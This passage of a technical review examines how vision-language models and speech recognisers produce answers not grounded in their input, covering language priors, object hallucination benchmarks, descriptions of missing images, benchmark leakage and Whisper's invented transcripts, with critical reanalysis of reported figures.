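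The third error, prior substitution, occurs when a model answers from expectation instead of measuring both things it was asked to compare. On two tasks that asked for the differences between paired panels, models missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences and reported false differences at most 21% of the time. GPT-5.5 answered "none" on nearly every item at its three highest effort settings. A program that always answers "none" would never report a false difference, so the low false-difference rates are not evidence that the models compared the panels carefully.

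ActiveVision measures behaviour, so it can't establish why a model fails. The model may not return to the right place in the picture, or the visual tokens there may be too coarse to show which strand passes over the other. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation. The probe results make that explanation plausible, but nobody has run those probes on these pictures.

### Agents that write their own vision code

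A model can also get a closer look by writing programs that crop, enlarge or measure the image. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 85 pictures to three coding agents. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6%. Fable 5's number of correct answers rose from three to 43.

The gains depended on whether code could substitute for visual perception. Agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it against each candidate. Codex solved only one of the 25 tracing items, and the Fable 5 agent solved ten. None of the three agents ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

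A small visual error can spoil a sound calculation. In one task, an agent had to count the enclosed areas in a picture of a network of strands and beads. It used Euler's formula, which gives E − V + 1 enclosed areas for a connected flat network with E strands and V beads. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 10. The agent's program missed some strands and beads against a cobblestone background, counted 67 and 56, and returned 12. In a maze task, another agent's program treated a shadowed hedge as an open corridor. The agent looked at the resulting route and accepted it, although a person could have seen at a glance that the route crossed a hedge.

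The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per picture, about 25 times as long as a person, and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

For newer models, analyzing a picture with code is still an incomplete substitute for viewing it. *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, compared Gemini 4 Carbon with and without a tool for viewing images. Without the tool, the model wrote image-processing scripts and redrew parts of pictures as text characters in its terminal. Although it used more computing power this way, its main score fell by 5.94 percentage points overall and by 34 to 72 points on material such as ultrasound scans and photographs of circuit boards.

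### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

ActiveVision focuses on tasks that are hard for models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, testing six leading systems on 34 visual abilities with 55 existing benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra usually performed best. The table compares its scores with those of people or a reference model, usually a specialist built for the task.

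| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | People 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | People 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | People 95.8 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | Specialist 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | Specialist 77.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | People 94.0 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | Specialist 0.44 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | Specialist 30.7 |
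| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | Specialist 57.1, people 82.0 |
| Locating described objects in aerial or satellite images | 26.4 | Specialist 75.5 |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do best when a task depends on meaning, and lag when the output must be exact or requires specialised visual knowledge. The scoring rules are consistent with this conclusion. In object detection, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a fairly loose box can pass. In depth estimation, every error in distance worsens the score, and GPT-6 Astra's error was about 1.4 times the specialist's.

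Restoration allows even less approximation because the score compares pixels with the original image. Ten decibels is a tenfold difference in mean squared error, so a 13-decibel gap means the general system's error was about 20 times as large. GPT-6 Astra, working through a separate image model, turned four pins into five in one dark photograph of a bowling alley. In pathology, the model could outline cell nuclei accurately but often misidentified their type.

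The comparisons also depend on the reference. In locating described objects in 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8. That was 27 points above the reference model, the older general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people scored 95.0. On some of the mathematical and medical questions, people scored low enough (78.7 and 45.5) that beating them is weak evidence of visual ability.

Tools and specialist models closed some gaps. GPT-6 Astra counted better when it used tools to mark each object and then counted the marks. Tools raised its costs by no more than 20% in the counting and text recognition tests, whereas more reasoning could multiply costs by up to 13, sometimes for a small gain. Specialist models helped substantially when the general model could call on them to locate objects in satellite images.

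*MarrBench* (2026) tested some newer models as agents on 54 classic vision tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, with confidence intervals that overlap widely. All ten models did worse on the 14 tasks with real images than on the 40 with computer-generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.8 on the generated images and 40.8 on the real ones. On a photograph of a circuit board, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol marked an obvious solder defect but missed a thin trace that Gemini found. The real and generated tasks also differ in content, so realism may not account for the whole drop.

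### Why counting scores range from 82.7% to 27.5%

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 2,876 questions that three adults each answered correctly within 60 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, both overall (65.6%) and on counting (27.5%). But the same model scored 82.7 on counting in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*.

The main reason is that Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly. If the test's designers discard 761 of those 827 and keep the rest of the test, 66 correct and 173 incorrect answers remain. The model's score drops from 82.7% to 27.6%, even though its answers haven't changed.

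The real studies began with different questions, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Su and colleagues don't say which models they used for screening, what threshold they applied or how many questions they removed, so nobody can calculate the score before filtering. HumanSightBench uses pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. This raises the model's score, so it can't explain the gap. If attempts at the same question are independent, a pass@3 of 65.6% is compatible with single-attempt accuracy as low as about 30%, since 1 − 0.7³ is 65.7%.

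GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar contrast. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) gives the model's counting scores as 10.7% on HumanSightBench and 62.4% on another test, PerceptionBench.

The score of 82.7 better shows how GPT-6 Astra compares with people, who scored 94.0, across a broad set of counting questions. It doesn't measure how often the model miscounts in everyday use, because Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks that leading models had not yet mastered. The 27.5% comes from a narrower set of 131 counting questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra failed 95 of them in all three attempts. Those 95 questions are useful for studying how the model fails, but not for estimating its failure rate.

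Filtering also makes it harder to compare models. If developers screen questions with one model and then test that same model, they have already removed many of the questions it can answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on tracing lines, a skill that ActiveVision found almost absent in earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28%. The gap is uncertain evidence of rapid progress, because the tracing category has only 25 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been one of the screening models. ActiveVision's results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models, and HumanSightBench did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model.

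Models score low on counting even without this kind of filtering, both on the computer-generated 3D objects and on video. *CountVideoBench* (2026) showed twenty people and a range of models the same ten frames from each of 104 videos. People gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, while the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 26.9% of the time. People had the advantage of unlimited time, but their errors also followed a different pattern. Their accuracy was at least 74% for every true count, while models did well on certain numbers and very poorly on the numbers next to them.

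## Answers that do not come from the picture

Many questions about pictures have a usual answer. For example, dogs have four legs, and chest X-rays that people ask about often show disease. A vision-language model may give the usual answer even when the picture shows something else or when there is no picture.

### How the usual word wins

At each step of writing an answer, the text so far and the picture both influence the probability of the next word. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, studied this with sentences that have a gap. One reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and its photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model may still fill in "volleyball". To measure the strength of the language prior, they first gave the model the sentence alone. If g is the word it guesses from the text and w is the correct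 word, then

prior strength = P(g | text) / ( P(g | text) + P(w | text) )

Suppose that, from the text alone, the probability of "volleyball" is 90% and that of "soccer" is 2%. The prior strength is 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.98, and "volleyball" is 45 times as likely as "soccer". If the picture favours "soccer" by a factor of 20, "volleyball" is still 45 / 20 = 2.25 times as likely. Real networks don't combine evidence this neatly, but the example shows how a picture can shift the probabilities substantially without changing the answer.

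In all five models that Fang and colleagues tested, a stronger prior went with fewer correct completions. They also asked four of the models yes/no questions about the pictures. Where Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only guess after receiving the image, it correctly answered 92.9% of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" and 87.5% of questions like "Are the women playing soccer?", but only 16.1% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" Fang and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise the evidence and still decide against it in the end.

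However, the correct answer is always "yes" for the first two kinds of question and always "no" for the third, so a model that says "yes" to nearly everything would get much the same scores. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because the same model answered 59.8% of the third kind correctly in cases where seeing the image had corrected its guess.

### Questions about absent objects

The tendency to answer "yes" was even more obvious in early tests of object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that isn't in the picture. Researchers used to measure this by having a model write captions and counting the absent objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the result depended heavily on the request. The model LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption"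 and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description", which led it to write longer texts. Longer texts have more room for error, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 photographs gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are either chosen at random, the most common in the whole collection, or those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, such as chairs when the picture shows a dining table without any.

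The best model, InstructBLIP, got 88.7% right with random objects, 81.4% with common ones and 74.4% with likely companions. This suggests that the model partly inferred objects from their usual surroundings. LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time and was barely more accurate than chance. Its F1 score, which Li and colleagues used as their main measure, was higher, at 67–69%, but a program that always answers "yes" would score 67%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100% (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5).

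*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, but adds a second set of photographs with questions about three absent objects for every present one, so a model that always answers "yes" would score only 25%. Neither set tests whether a model gets the number or properties of objects right.

### Animals with an extra leg

A harder test uses counterfactual images, which show something familiar with one element changed. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards and gave pumas a fifth leg. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy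 on the altered pictures and 2.12% on those of animals with an extra leg.

One of the seven categories raises the average to 17.05%. It consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would be right half the time. The other six categories average 11.4%. About three-quarters of all answers (75.7%) matched the usual answer. People counted the altered animals' legs correctly 93.75% of the time when they saw the animals for two seconds, and 50% of the time when they had a fifth of a second.

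In at least one model, the encoder had recorded the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, and the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than chance, and almost always answered "four". But it also scored only 65.52% at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, so its language model, with half a billion parameters, was evidently poor at counting even when there was no usual answer.

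Telling the five larger models to rely only on what was visible raised their average accuracy by less than two percentage points. Removing the background raised it by 21 points, to 38%. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking a point on each object, got 74.4% of the altered animals right but did badly on game boards and patterned grids. GPT-5, which came out later, scored 30.72% on the whole test.

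Newer models do better, but the gap remains. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of original and altered images, mostly with small counts. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered versions, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered images, compared with the third expected if errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options. Models gave the usual count more often when something was missing (64–67% of the time) than when something had been added (22–36%).

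Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced words such as "parrot" in the question with "animal", which made almost no difference. The models must therefore have reached the wrong answer by identifying the parrot from the picture and then recalling how many legs parrots have. Three changes each improved accuracy by only about four points: blurring everything except the counted parts, warning the models that images might be altered, and letting them reason before answering.

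The effect also depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on counting fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones, and nearly all its wrong answers were those that prior knowledge would suggest. On industrial images, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University asked models questions about images without supplying any. *Mirage* (2026) defines a "mirage" as a description of a nonexistent image that a model gives without expressing doubt. The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories. GPT-5 judged the replies and marked those that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. All other replies counted as mirages, so the measure may include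 a few general answers that describe no image.

All the models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to 90–100%.

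The models described missing images less often in consumer chat apps than through APIs. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that difference. Models could receive a similar prompt in practice if an upload fails but the software still reports an attachment.

The team tested medical answers by falsely telling Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, then asking it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but replies naming a disease together outnumbered them. Many of these diseases were urgent or serious, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asking for a diagnosis may itself encourage a model to name a disease, and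 the experiment covered only one model. Even so, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a convincing diagnosis of cancer.

### What a blind score measures

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. A model that gets 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60 / 80 = 0.75. But if each question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%, and subtracting this from both accuracies gives a corrected score of 35 / 55 = 0.64. On yes/no questions, guessing gives 50%, so the corrected score is 10 / 30 = 0.33. Uncorrected mirage scores therefore aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options.

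Correcting for chance also changes the real results. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 0.67, or 0.52 after the correction. Asadi and colleagues state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro got 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM right without images and 77.8% with them, so its gain of 39.9 points was greater than its accuracy without images. The counts may come from a separate run.

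A high blind score shows that a benchmark's questions can often be answered without the images, through the wording of the questions, patterns in the answer options or copies in the training data. A model with a high blind score may still use the images it is given. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without images. With images, one answers 80 correctly and the other still answers 60. Their blind scores are identical, but only the first model benefits from the images.

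A model can use images and still score the same without them. For example, it may read the colour of a fire engine from a photograph, but it would also have answered "red" without one. To tell whether an answer comes from the picture or from prior knowledge, testers need a picture that contradicts the expected answer, such as one of a puma with five legs.

Leakage varies greatly between tests. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of material, from X-rays to video frames, and found that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points to accuracy. On the Humanity's Sixth Sense benchmark, the best model's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% in the blind control. Audio-language models can also answer questions about recordings they haven't received.

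The Stanford study also found leakage in ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must have learned patterns in the text, and the radiologists had no comparable practice with them. The result is strong evidence against using ReXVQA to compare machines with doctors, but it doesn't show how the multimodal models reached their answers.

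Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its score on questions asked without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. They suggest that models have two ways of operating, and that behaving as if an image were present lets them use extra cues. The warning may simply make the model more cautious, and the study didn't examine the model's internal workings. In either case, a test that announces the missing image can underestimate how well a model can score on a benchmark without its images.

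### Removing the leaked questions

The Stanford team's remedy, B-Clean, filters existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The evaluator deletes every question that at least one model got right, then tests all the models on the rest with the images restored. The evaluator can also train a text-only model to find more questions with predictable answers, but the table shows the results without that step.

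| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Lucky guesses could explain many of the deletions. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of them, even if none of the questions can be answered without the picture. B-Clean deleted about 75% of MMMU-Pro, so the share that can be answered without the picture may be much smaller.

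The cleaned scores are also biased, much like those from the counting test whose designers removed the questions models answered well. The cleaning left only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, so if one of them always repeated its blind answer, it would score zero. This helps explain why GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

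The same feature makes the MMMU-Pro result good evidence that models do use images. GPT-5.1 got all 428 remaining questions wrong without the images, but 67.1% right with them. If it had just switched to another option at random on each question, it would have scored about 33%.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Blind controls compare whole sets of answers, but a doctor or an engineer would want to know whether a particular answer came from the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from a model's internal activations while the image was present. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it is a mirage, so they used a substitute label.

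The researchers ran each question with and without the image. If the two replies gave the same answer and their wording had a similarity above 0.7, the reply with the image counted as mirage-like. If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, the reply with the image counted as not mirage-like. They left out unclear cases. They also had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where some phrasings produced a mirage-like reply and others did not. Two such phrasings share an image and a meaning, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

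Guessing on these pairs would be right 50% of the time. Simple probes of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's main internal activations were right 57–72% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and a classifier that saw only the words of the replies was right 45–59% of the time. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was right 76–96% of the time.

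A serious weakness of the label is that it can apply to answers that came from the image. Suppose a model says "no abnormality" about a missing X-ray, then receives a real X-ray, examines it properly and says "no abnormality" again. The method labels the second answer mirage-like because it matches the first. The probe may therefore detect questions that the model would answer the same way without the image, rather than answers that ignored the image.

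The difference probe's high accuracy partly follows from how the labels and activations are defined. The label depends on whether the two replies have similar wording, and many of the activations are averages over the words of the reply. Two nearly identical replies therefore tend to produce similar averages, while a description of lungs and a complaint about a missing image do not.

Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are rough and their evidence is correlational. Based on differences between benchmarks, they hypothesize that models produce mirages sometimes by answering from the text alone and sometimes by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Researchers could test this by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the answers change.

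### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training objective. They show that the best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by exactly

I(A; V | Q)

The conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow, the rest are green, and each photograph shows which colour the banana is. On questions about colour, a model that ignores the photographs and predicts these proportions has an average loss of 0.20, while a model that reads them perfectly has a loss of zero. If half the bananas were green, the model that ignores the photographs would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question nearly determines the answer.

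Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model doesn't learn from them to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model answers as if it had been shown the image most likely to accompany the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, this could also explain the bias towards disease.

One remedy is to check the image before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate CLIP encoder to test whether the image matches the question. Across 14 models, the best combinations of checks cut mirage rates from 57.3–75.0% to about 6–7%.

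Ahmed and colleagues instead changed the training. They first taught the model to match questions with their images. They then paired each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to answer only when the image was correct. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the rest involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. These cases are hard for people too. Two human judges disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to these images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

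The trained models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was correct. Across four training runs of the same model, the refusal rate on valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%.

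## Speech recognisers that write words nobody said

Speech recognisers can transcribe words nobody said, an error much like describing a missing image. Given a recording of an empty room, a recogniser should return nothing, but many return a fluent phrase. Most research on this problem concerns OpenAI's Whisper, which remains popular four years after its release. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper's large-v3 version.

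### How silence becomes a sentence

Silence, background noise or a long pause gives Whisper's decoder little evidence for any word, so its output depends mainly on what was common in the training transcripts. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that nobody curated Whisper's training data by hand, so clips of silence, noise or music may have been paired with unrelated text. If a video ends with music and its caption reads "Thanks for watching", training teaches the model to transcribe music as that phrase.

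Whisper has a filter for segments without speech, but it discards a segment only if the special token for no speech has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1. Stock phrases can easily fail to meet the second condition because their first word makes the rest predictable. Suppose the four words of "thank you for watching" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. Their logarithms average −0.37, so Whisper keeps the phrase even though its first word had a low probability.

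*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) supports this account with a comparison of two recognisers on 8,732 short clips of city noise. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, while Conformer-CTC, which has no decoder trained to continue text, did so for 13.52%. The two models also differ in training and size, so the decoder may not be the only cause.

Newer recognisers that feed sound into a pretrained language model have a similar weakness. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the attention weights in a small recogniser of this type. These weights determine how much the recogniser draws on each part of its input. The deeper layers gave more weight to the sound for ordinary words, but every layer gave nearly all the weight to text for words the recogniser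 invented.

When Yan and colleagues enlarged the language model in their own improved design from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the system's word error rate fell from 6.6% to 4.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 8.7% to 12.8%. The rise is hard to interpret because the reported rates don't seem to match their definition, which is invented words divided by words in the reference transcript. The smaller model's rate for all inserted words, which should include invented ones, was only 0.74%. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of the errors, it could rise even as the number of invented words falls.

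### What word error rate misses

Written as a formula,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N the words in the reference. If nobody spoke, N is zero and the score is undefined. Researchers therefore usually report the share of silent or noisy clips for which the recogniser writes anything.

The score also barely reflects rare but serious errors in long recordings. Suppose a medical appointment contains 2,000 words, and a recogniser transcribes them all correctly but adds "She is allergic to penicillin". Its word error rate is 5 / 2,000 = 0.25%. A second recogniser whose only errors are 40 omissions of "the" has a rate of 2%, eight times as high. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) also reports that word error rate does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones.

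*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) proposes a fabrication rate, which counts how many times per hour of audio a recogniser inserts or substitutes at least a set number of words in a row. If the minimum is five words, an invented sentence about a penicillin allergy counts once, and a missing "the" doesn't count. Dividing by time makes the measure usable on silent recordings. However, it gives a false allergy the same weight as five harmless wrong words.

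### Interviews and hospital records

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 interview clips through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The team transcribed each clip twice because invented text often changes from one run to the next. They manually checked clips where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the real speech. In one clip, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

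They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that are identical in both runs. They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be potentially harmful, for example because they contained violence, false health conditions or links to websites. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people".

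Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since on average 41% of a recording from the aphasia group contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that included both aphasia and the share of silence, more silence predicted invented text, while aphasia had no clear additional effect. But within the aphasia group, clips with invented text were only slightly more silent than the others (42.4% versus 40.6%), so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

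Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla estimated that its tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool erased the original recordings, so nobody could later check a transcript against what the patient said.

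Even a low error rate per clip can make an error likely over a whole appointment. If 1% of ten-second clips contain invented text and the errors are independent, a 15-minute appointment has about a 60% chance of containing some invented text (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, so its error rate may have been very different.

Medical transcription still had problems in 2026. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. None of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison of two scribes, which improved some measures of doctors' burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. A scribe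 transcribes an appointment and then writes a note, so a wrong drug name may be a mishearing, an invention or a mistake in the summary.

### The same few phrases

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal sounds, machinery, artificial noise and silence. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common made up more than half. Whisper also produced subtitle credits, which suggests that many of the phrases came from video captions.

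The length of a recording mattered more than the type of sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the 10-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. Changing the length usually changed the invented phrase too, so a particular sound doesn't reliably produce a particular text.

Barański and colleagues also added noise before, after or on both sides of 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected invented or endlessly repeated text in 0.3% of the results with one second of added noise, 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. They report that the position of the noise also affected the rate, but they give figures only by length. The increase was greatest once recordings exceeded 30 seconds, the most Whisper processes at once. Beyond that point,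 Whisper applies extra rules to continue the transcript, which may contribute to the errors.

### Beyond Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the 187 clips where Whisper had invented text. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But choosing clips on which Whisper had failed gave the other services an advantage.

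Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison on real speech in *HALAS*. They ran seven recognisers (four versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia) on 119 hours of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 of the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most and marked any words that had no phonetic match in the recording.

All seven systems invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. Nvidia's three models ranged from 30.4% to 33.7%, higher than Whisper large-v3 at 23.8%. The team chose difficult clips, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The systems also invented many of the same phrases, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", and each system's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions on average.

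Some invented text appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. Detecting it automatically is difficult. The best detector for Whisper large-v3 used the model's internal states. It found 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and only 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged contained any.

Recognisers built on large language models also write text when given pure noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did this for 25.2% of noise recordings and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, wrote text for 4.5%.

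### Filters and changes to the network

Two simple remedies are to remove silence and noise before transcription with a voice activity detector, which detects speech, and to delete repeated text and phrases the recogniser is known to insert afterwards. Barański and colleagues (2025) tested both on speech with noise added before or after it. Without either remedy, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%; the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. The detector reduced it to 8.0%, the phrase filter to 17.1%, and the two together to 6.5%.

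The phrase filter also removed every hallucination the team could detect, but this was guaranteed because they counted only repeated text and phrases on the filter's own list. Such a list can't safely include "thank you", because people really say it. Voice detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that Silero, a popular one, was right on only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

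Wang and colleagues tried to repair Whisper itself. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, units that draw information from other positions in the text. They switched off each numbered head in turn across the layers, then tried combinations of those that contributed most to the invented text. Switching off three heads reduced the share of noise clips for which Whisper produced text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but made speech recognition less accurate. They then left all the heads on and retrained only those three, using noise paired with empty transcripts. This cut the share to 15.51% with almost no loss of accuracy on speech.

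Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, change the decoder's internal states without retraining. They collected its states on noise clips for which it invented text and on clips it correctly left blank, and found the main directions in which the two groups differ. If B is a matrix whose rows are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the method replaces a state h with

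h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

where α sets the strength. For example, if h is (3, 4), the only direction is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new state is (0, 4). The change raises the probability of the no-speech token on noise, so Whisper's own filter discards more of the invented text. To protect real speech, a gated version applies the change only when the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

Aparin and colleagues instead alter the encoder. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents internal states as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. They then adjust the features most associated with invented text. The table compares these methods on Whisper large-v3, using the same collection of city noise and a standard set of clearly read English audiobooks.

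| Repair | Noise clips with invented text | Word error rate on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
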